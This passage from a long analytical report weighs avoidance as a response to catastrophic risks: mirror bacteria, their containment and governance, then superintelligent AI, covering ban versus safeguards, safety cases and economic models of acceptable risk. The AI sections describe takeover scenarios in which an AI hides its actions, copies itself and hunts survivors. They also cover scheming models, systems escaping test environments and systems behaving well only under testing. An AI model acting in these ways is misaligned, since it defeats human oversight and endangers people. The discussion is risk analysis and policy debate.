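Viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria. A phage has to attach to molecules on the bacterium's surface and then use the bacterium's machinery to copy itself. Neither step should work on a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues state without qualification that mirror bacteria would resist natural phages. This is a strong inference, because a mirror bacterium's machinery cannot read a natural phage's genes.

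They are more cautious about other natural enemies, writing that mirror bacteria may resist many of the single-celled predators that eat bacteria and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce. A predator might swallow a mirror bacterium without being able to digest it, which would kill the bacterium but give the predator little nourishment.

Researchers can test whether antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria without making one. By symmetry, an ordinary antibiotic should affect a mirror bacterium exactly as a mirror antibiotic affects an ordinary one. When researchers tried mirror versions of four antibiotics on 18 ordinary bacteria, three had no effect at any dose tested. The fourth, a version of aztreonam, affected only a few of the bacteria and was at least 500 times weaker than the ordinary drug. The ordinary versions of these four drugs would therefore be nearly useless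 against similar mirror bacteria.

### Spread that nobody could reverse

The last part of the argument is the least certain, because it rests on ecology and no experiment has tested it. If mirror bacteria could infect many species and survive outside them, animals would carry them, and the bacteria would evolve and adapt to new habitats as they spread. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species with few predators, and cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

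People who survived one exposure would face others, because the bacteria would remain in soil and water. Crops and livestock could die too. The loss of a few important species could disrupt whole ecosystems, according to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, editor of the news site The Debrief.

Adamala and colleagues do not claim that this would happen. A mirror bacterium with a narrow range of hosts might invade only some ecosystems. They think even that could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm, but such harm would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

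### How strong the argument is

The technical report reaches an alarming conclusion without direct evidence that it would come true. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. According to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*, Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

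The argument also requires that mirror bacteria would find enough food, evade immunity, escape their natural enemies and spread worldwide. Suppose each of these has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%. They are probably not independent, because they all depend on how much biology relies on handedness. If they were all true or all false together, the chance would be 50%. The starting figures are invented, so neither result is an estimate of the real risk.

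Most of the authors were sceptical at first. Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reported that David Relman, a Stanford immunologist and one of the 38 authors, said they could not find a fatal flaw in their reasoning after several years. Failing to disprove a danger is weak evidence for it unless people have tried hard and had a reason to want to succeed. Several authors had such a reason, because the conclusion ended a project they had hoped to pursue. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings.

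Others question who is promoting the warning. At a 2026 debate held at WHO, speakers discussed how public agencies in the United States, China and Europe had paid for early mirror biology, while philanthropies linked to longtermism had supported much of the recent work on its risks. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account by GESDA, the Geneva foundation that organised the debate, asks whose worldview is shaping the agenda. The question is fair, but a funder's worldview does not affect how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Scientists also raised the concern before these funders were involved, warning in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

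The argument holds even if the chance of disaster is small. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll of 82,000. Kent asked physicists to show that the risk from a collider was far smaller than this, and they had strong theoretical reasons to think it was zero. Biologists have no comparable reason to think that mirror bacteria would be safe.

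### Why laboratory safeguards would not be enough

Scientists might try to make a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside the laboratory. The usual method, synthetic auxotrophy, is to alter the bacterium so that it needs a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. But a mutation can remove this dependence. A litre of dense culture contains about 10¹² cells, so if one cell in 100 million mutates in this way, about 10,000 could live without the nutrient.

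Adding a second dependence greatly lowers the risk of escape. If both fail independently at the same illustrative mutation rate, the expected number of escaped cells per litre is 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 10,000. But a factory that grew 10,000 litres would still produce one escaped cell on average. Adamala and colleagues accept that several dependences would lower the risk, but not to zero. Sealed laboratories would help too, but even in high-containment laboratories people make mistakes and equipment fails.

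People can also remove safeguards on purpose. The first mirror bacterium would be extremely hard to make, but Adamala and colleagues think that turning a safe version into a dangerous one would be comparatively easy. Others could copy the published method and leave out the safeguards. The British experts had the same doubt about built-in "safety switches". Even a perfectly contained bacterium could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, by showing other people that mirror life is possible and how to make it.

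### Why medicines could not protect ecosystems

Doctors would have some defenses against mirror bacteria. A few existing antibiotics are achiral, or are mixtures of both mirror-image forms, and should work on them. Chemists could also make mirror versions of other antibiotics, which by symmetry would kill mirror bacteria as well as the originals kill ordinary ones. These might be toxic to people even if the originals are not. When researchers gave four mirror antibiotics to mice, high doses of two of them killed every animal, but lower doses killed none. Vaccines also look possible, since fragments of mirror protein attached to an ordinary carrier protein produced strong antibody responses in mice.

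Supplying such medicines to everyone would be much harder. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that manufacturing and distributing them worldwide would be as difficult as in a new pandemic, and that the bacteria might become resistant. People might also have to keep taking the medicines, because the bacteria would remain in the environment and could reinfect them.

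Medicine could not protect wild plants and animals because, as the British experts pointed out, nobody could treat entire ecosystems with antibiotics. Scientists might instead release mirror phages, which would spread by themselves, but according to the technical report, these have little realistic prospect of averting large and irreversible harm. Ordinary phages have not wiped out ordinary bacteria, so mirror phages would probably reduce the number of mirror bacteria without eliminating them. Farmers could grow resistant crops, if anyone could develop them in time, but these would not protect the rest of the food chain.

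These measures could still save many lives, and a small protected population might prevent a catastrophe from ending in extinction. Adamala and colleagues support research on detection, immunity and countermeasures, provided that it is open and international and does not involve making a mirror bacterium or its key components.

### Waiting for a warning

Governments usually regulate a technology as they learn about its effects, an approach called adaptive governance. It worked well enough for many chemicals and medicines because the first harms were limited and people could withdraw the product. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, rejects this approach for mirror life and sets the goal of preventing its creation "by anyone, anywhere". Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable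 warning signs. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

Scientists can still watch for technical progress, such as longer strands of mirror DNA. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters to predict milestones on the way to mirror life, which could help governments estimate how much time is left. But a milestone is only evidence that scientists are closer to making the organism, and reveals little about what it would do once it existed. The British experts thought many of the risks would remain unclear until then. They nevertheless recommended monitoring the research, agreeing on safeguards case by case, and preparing for an outbreak in proportion to its currently low likelihood.

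Like RAND, the British experts wanted to prevent anyone from developing self-replicating mirror organisms, and they favored guidelines that would do this. They differ from RAND mainly in how much they trust governments to tighten the rules in time as the science advances. Governments could probably do so if progress is slow and public, but new rules could come too late if a breakthrough lets a laboratory skip several steps.

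### What RAND proposes

Kalra and colleagues think some scientists may try to create mirror life despite the danger. These scientists might reject the evidence, believe they could control the risks, or expect to use mirror bacteria as a weapon. A strategy aimed only at known enemies would therefore miss some of them, including well-meaning researchers in friendly countries.

The plan has two lines of effort:

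- The United States would work with the other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments, open scientific collaboration and early norms of restraint.
- It would promote restraint among scientists at home, in allied countries and worldwide, by reducing the incentives to build mirror life and by monitoring and verifying what laboratories do.

The United States would also promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so, because having its own mirror bacteria would not protect it from another country's. Nuclear-armed states can at least claim that their arsenals deter an attack, but a country that released mirror bacteria could not keep them from reaching its own people and farms. A government that believed it could control them might disagree, so Kalra and colleagues want shared assessments of the risk before anyone starts to compete.

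They oppose secrecy for the same reason. Secret American research, even on defences, might look to China like a weapons programme and lead it to start one. An agreement among allies alone could provoke the same competition. They want the United States to begin work on laws and treaties now, because these take years. They also want it to treat medicines and other defences as a limited backup.

### Where to stop

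A ban on all research into mirror molecules would hold back useful work. Drugs made from these molecules can last longer because enzymes break them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Researchers also hope to use mirror molecules against antibiotic-resistant bacteria and to store data in durable mirror DNA. The British experts opposed ending all such research, and Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most of it.

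Mirror bacteria would be useful mainly for making these molecules. WHO and Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make the molecules without them. But the British notes report that chemistry cannot yet produce some promising mirror components at scale, and describe this as a key motive for building mirror organisms. Avoiding mirror bacteria may therefore delay some medicines or make them more expensive. That drawback is small compared with the possible harm, and governments could reduce it by funding better methods of chemical production.

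The harder dispute is about how far short of a living cell scientists should stop.

| Possible limit | Who suggests it | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mirror DNA | Government Office for Science, as an example | Some data storage, but not short strands for drugs |
| Mirror ribosome | Some scientists, according to WHO | Cheap production of mirror proteins |
| Mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Little research with another purpose |

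A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce useful mirror proteins without a living mirror cell, which would remove one of the main reasons to build such a cell. But it could also make the thousands of different proteins that a mirror bacterium needs, which would remove one of the main obstacles to building one. Researchers have already made mirror copies of ribosomal RNA, one of the ribosome's two main ingredients. Speakers at the 2026 Geneva debate called the mirror ribosome a crucial milestone that has not yet been reached.

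Stopping research before the mirror ribosome leaves more of the difficult steps between permitted work and a mirror bacterium than stopping at the genome, which allows more useful research but relies on a later barrier that may weaken as other techniques improve. Adamala and colleagues want anyone who tries to build a mirror bacterium to face several steps that are difficult, slow and expensive. That is a good reason to treat the ribosome as a limit, at least until biologists know whether having a mirror ribosome would let them build a mirror cell quickly. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, argued more generally for a few narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules against every imaginable danger. Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA.

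### What governments and institutions have done

Scientists have moved faster than governments. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 2025 for the first conference on the feasibility and risks of mirror bacteria. By October that year, the Carnegie Endowment reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed that nobody should create them. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the wider field.

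International bodies have mostly issued advice. *Mirror Life*, a 2025 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. It recommends a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could cross them. In February 2026, WHO described the possible harm as catastrophic and the foreseeable benefits as few. It quoted the scientists' call not to create mirror organisms and offered its existing guidance on hazardous research as a framework for governments.

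The same month, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a statement calling for joint international efforts to assess emerging biological risks (NTI and CACDA, 2026). In unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts had found significant agreement on the risks both countries faced. Such talks cannot commit either government, but Kalra and colleagues want to build on this kind of contact.

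Governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life as of July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Adam Day of the United Nations University attributed a similar delay in acting on climate change to "policy lag" rather than a failure to foresee the danger. He observed that technologies often attract serious regulation only after markets depend on them. No company yet depends on mirror bacteria, so a ban now would not close any factories or take products away from anyone.

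Funders could act sooner than legislatures. Adamala and colleagues want funders to announce that they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. If the project would cost about half a billion dollars, few laboratories could attempt it without a large grant or government support. But the UN board expects technical progress to lower the cost and let more people try. Refusing to fund the work would then be less effective.

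## Superintelligent AI and the dispute over safeguards or a ban

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Like mirror bacteria, it doesn't exist yet, so people could still avoid the hazard by not creating it. But chemists can make most useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, while nobody knows another way to get everything people hope for from superintelligence. Some people want a ban, while others would build it with safeguards that lower the risk and would accept the risk that remains.

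Experts disagree widely about the size of the existential risk from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

### The case for a ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

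The first is that nobody can reliably set an AI system's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about. Programmers don't write aims into a modern system; they train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Many different aims could produce the same scores, and the differences may appear only when the system can do things it couldn't do in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but they later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

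The second premise is that engineers would get only one attempt. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

The third is that people could not defend themselves afterwards. A superintelligent system might conceal what it was doing, copy itself to many computers and track down survivors. In the formula for the three layers of defence, *g* and *e* would both be close to 1, so only prevention could help.

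This third premise needs the most support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one step isn't evidence for the others. They also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back. Everyone might survive, but humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

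Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can sign it if they think that the risk is unknown and that a few companies shouldn't take it on everyone's behalf, even if they don't think disaster is nearly certain.

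### The case for building it with safeguards

In the formula *c* = *a* × *s*, a ban lowers *a*, the chance that anybody builds superintelligence. Supporters of safeguards think these measures can lower *s*, the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if somebody builds it. Developers can study each system and fix the problems they find before building a stronger one.

Bostrom expects progress to be fastest once researchers have a system ready to launch. They could run it in a closed environment, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the safety work. This partly answers the second premise, because researchers could test the system many times before launching it. This answer fails if the system can escape, or if it behaves well only while people are testing it.

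The possible benefits of superintelligence are enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It could also lower other existential risks by helping people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If it did, it might end the time of perils, a possibility that Thorstad left aside. Deciding whether such benefits justify the risk is an example of what Baum calls a great downside dilemma.

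The third argument is that a ban may not hold, or may do harm of its own. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen:

- Developers could move to less cooperative countries or work in secret.
- An exemption for national security could shift the work to armies, with less public oversight.
- Computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended.
- Governments could build a powerful surveillance apparatus to enforce the ban.
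- A temporary pause could become permanent, and the benefits would never arrive.

He gives no probabilities for these, so the list alone isn't enough to determine whether a ban would be worse than no ban. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would also consider the last item much better than the alternative.

### What a safety case leaves behind

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and researchers now want AI developers to write them too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain the process that should lie behind one:

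1. Engineers identify the hazards.
2. They eliminate the hazards that they can.
3. They make the other hazards less likely to cause harm, or make the harm less severe.
4. They document the residual risk, and somebody decides whether to accept it.

An AI model may be able to help with chemical or biological weapons because its training data include relevant information. The data are too vast for developers to remove all such information. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further measures for requests it fails to refuse, but some risk will remain.

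"Elimination" here means removing a dangerous feature from a system that developers still intend to build, whereas a ban would avoid the whole system. But a safety case can begin before a product is finished. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the possible harms of a new design before anyone develops it, when they can still abandon it easily.

Some critics fault many AI safety cases for starting too late and relying on tests that found nothing wrong. When aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe, they show how their decisions throughout its design made a crash less likely, as well as reporting that it didn't crash during tests. Relying on tests is a bigger problem for AI if a system might behave differently when nobody is testing it.

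In established industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it, within rules set by regulators and standards bodies. Feakins and colleagues think that regulators, users and developers all need a say in how much risk to tolerate. Advanced AI doesn't yet have comparable standards, so developers largely set their own limits through voluntary commitments. Kent objected to a similar arrangement for colliders, in which the laboratory chose the people who judged whether its experiment was safe.

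British safety law requires a risk to be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the possible harm infinite. No cost would then be disproportionate, so a developer could never stop reducing the risk.

Counting only people alive today makes the test usable, but it is still extremely strict. With 8.2 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200 lives in expectation, worth $82 billion at $10 million per life. A developer who wanted to leave that much risk in place would have to show that removing it would cost far more than $82 billion.

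Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, as an example of risk reduction. The two organisations used a training method to cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. This is a large improvement, but to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a developer would also need to know how often the model would have a chance to do serious harm and whether anybody would stop it.

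### A climb to Armageddon

Safeguards might also make the eventual catastrophe worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument for this as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion most people would reject.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent her fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. It would be better to refuse and let her break a few bones.

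The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people use safety measures than if they don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

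Together these imply that people shouldn't provide safety measures for AI. The argument doesn't apply to most other precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Even if its premises are true, the argument only compares giving the climber chalk with refusing it while she keeps climbing. Anyone who could bring her down would do that instead. The argument therefore supports a ban at least as well as it supports building AI without safeguards, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain kinds of AI research among its possible consequences. The argument also has less force once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if the damage has a maximum, the argument applies only below the height at which a fall might be fatal.

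### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this:

- Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment.
- Near-perfect safety takes precision, while doing harm does not. Making a dartboard's bullseye ten times smaller can make it more than ten times as hard to hit.
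- If AI strengthens attack and defence equally, the balance will still fluctuate, and the first time attack gets ahead will be more disastrous the later it comes.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but an imperfect safeguard doesn't make failure certain. As with existential risk over many centuries, the chance of eventual failure depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If the chance of a first failure is 10% this year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 19%. Fallible people and equipment may well keep the yearly risk from falling below some minimum, in which case a failure would eventually happen. But if that minimum were 0.1% a year, it would take about 700 years for a failure to become more likely than not.

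The argument can hold without certainty, though. If safeguards make a failure ten times less likely but a hundred times as deadly, the expected number of deaths rises tenfold. Safeguards lower expected harm only if they cut the probability of failure by a larger factor than they raise the damage.

The second reply is mitigation: assuming that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they doubt that such measures could limit the damage from a very powerful system, because damage is harder to repair than to cause and deaths cannot be reversed.

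They add that mitigation could make the date of a failure less predictable, which raises the expected harm if the danger is growing quickly. For example, if the harm equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average harm is (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units.

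However, some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea. The kind of safeguard developers use therefore matters a great deal. Like the handles, limits on what an AI system can access would also limit the damage if it failed. A test that only reassures investors would not, which makes it more like chalk.

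The third reply, holism, is that people should look beyond the first failure. One version holds that a serious failure would teach people how to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Their answer treats the climbs as separate, but a climber can learn from one fall how to avoid the next, provided the climber survives it.

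Another version is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a dangerous gamble, because for every possible long-term benefit there is a possible harm to weigh against it.

The last version applies if the worst disaster will happen whatever people do. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack would then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total deaths would fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that no later AI catastrophe is certain, and that AI that looks safe could attract more money and so bring the catastrophe sooner. They agree that this case is complicated.

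If AI is growing more powerful regardless of safeguards, a safeguard that only delays the first failure means that the system that fails will be a stronger one. The puzzle therefore arises even if developers don't treat each improvement in safety as permission to build stronger systems.

### When growth is worth a risk of extinction

Jones, in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop. In one version of his model, a planner runs AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while AI is running, but each year also carries a probability δ of extinction. The planner maximises

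e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start and u is the value, or utility, of a year of life at a given level of consumption. Let v be the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as g is greater than δv, so the planner should stop when

v = g/δ

As in Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they get richer, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises with wealth. How fast it rises depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, and v starts at 6, the planner should stop when v reaches 10.

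| θ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

When θ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a rich person's consumption is worth as much as doubling a poor person's. The planner then accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. At higher values, the benefit of extra consumption soon becomes too small to justify risking people's lives. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), explosive growth outweighs the existential risk in Jones's model only if utility is close to logarithmic or AI greatly extends life expectancy. Longer lives can justify more risk because the planner is then risking lives to gain years of life, which lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

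Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They set θ at 1.5, discount the future by 3% a year and assume that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. If the whole risk comes at once, when AI takes over, they find that society should build the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers were about 20 to 35 times that limit.

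### How much to spend on safeguards

Jones also asks how much society should spend on safety if someone will build advanced AI anyway. He compares this spending with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His calculation, like Shulman and Thornley's, doesn't require concern for future generations.

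If N people each spend an amount x on safety, the remaining risk in his model is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. At $10 million, the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

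The full model gives larger amounts. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and society has ten years to act. Money can remove half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
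| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. His case for spending is therefore strong only if safety research works reasonably well, and he assumes how well it works rather than measuring it.

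Jones doesn't consider a ban, which could matter more than how much is spent on safeguards. In his baseline, even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%, and the best level of spending leaves 0.67%. Both are above the 0.28% at which Growiec and Prettner would refuse to build AI at all. The two models use different assumptions, so this comparison doesn't prove that people should abstain. But heavy spending on safeguards could be worthwhile and still leave too much risk to justify building AI.

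### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

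(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer, although some would die in the meantime. The table gives the waiting times that maximise life expectancy, for different initial risks and different rates at which safety work reduces them.

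| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If launching superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year lowers it by two percentage points. But each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that has an 80% chance of success. This reduces their chance of benefiting by two points as well, so there is little reason to wait much longer. If the risk starts at 50%, the best time to launch under the same assumptions is after 9.4 years, when the chance that everyone dies is about 19%.

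The residual risk is this high partly because Bostrom simplifies an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come later in life. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate and keeping his other assumptions, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

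The choice to count only existing people matters even more. If the goal is humanity's survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that this background risk is 0.1% a year, that a successful launch would end it, and that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The chance of survival is then highest after a wait of about 38 years, when the AI risk is below 1%. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set this perspective aside, and that anyone deciding which date was best overall would have to consider it.

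Bostrom's results also depend on how much people value a very long life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and he allows for this in a later version of the model. He also shows that discounting future years by 3% can reverse the answer. In his model, if the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, people should launch at once if they don't discount future years, but never launch if they do.

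A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would do less harm than waiting ten years does now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but he thinks it is more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away.

In his more detailed model, safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have a system they could launch. The best plan is often to develop it quickly and pause for a few months or years before launching. He prefers to let test results decide the launch date rather than fix it in advance, so that people launch sooner if the system passes its tests and later if it keeps failing them. But in the model, a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes each test 80% of the time. Developers would also have to be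 willing to stop after a failed test, even with competitors close behind.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favours faster development in some versions of his model but makes no policy recommendation. Nobody controls the launch date, and he thinks a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

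### Between a ban and unrestricted development in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group doesn't think people can prevent it permanently, but thinks they can slow its development enough for the world to prepare. The benefit of a 14-year delay would depend on what researchers achieve in that time. If safety work reduced a 50% risk by a tenth each year, about 11% would remain in 2040, compared with about 43% if it reduced the risk by only a hundredth each year.

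AI companies mostly rely on safeguards. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk Anthropic accepts can therefore depend on how close its competitors are, even though their progress doesn't make its own system safer.

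In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Outside evaluators could give the public a more reliable account of the remaining risk, but with this measure alone, the companies would still decide whether to accept that risk.

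## When avoidance is the only response, and whether it can hold

Abstaining can't protect anyone from an asteroid, but a scientist who could build a mirror bacterium can decide not to. The table compares the six cases. For the physics experiments, it describes the disasters people feared, which physicists have good reason to think impossible.

| Case | Does the hazard exist already? | Does it start with a voluntary act? | Can people stop the harm once it begins? | Can people survive it? | Can they get the benefits another way? | How many must abstain? | Can others check? |
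|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supereruptions | Yes | No | Small asteroids, with decades of warning; eruptions, no | Usually | No benefits to replace | None | Not applicable |
| Smallpox | Yes, in two laboratories | Yes, since eradication, apart from accidents | Yes, by ring vaccination | Yes | Mostly | Two governments, and anyone able to synthesise the virus | Known stocks, yes; synthesis, hardly |
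| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, apart from accidents | Probably not in a large war | Probably, for some | Disputed | Nine governments, and any others that could build a bomb | Partly |
| Physics experiments | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | A few laboratories | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | Mostly | A few laboratories now, more later | Partly |
| Superintelligent AI | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Not all of them, as far as anyone knows | Several companies and governments now, more later | Partly |

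Avoidance is the only response when a danger would begin with a voluntary act and no safeguard, containment or resilience would be enough. It works only if everyone who could start the danger abstains. A danger can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

A collider that really could destroy the Earth would meet both conditions. Few laboratories could build one, and nobody could dig a 27-kilometre tunnel like the LHC's in secret. Mirror bacteria may also meet both conditions for now, though probably not once they are cheap to make.

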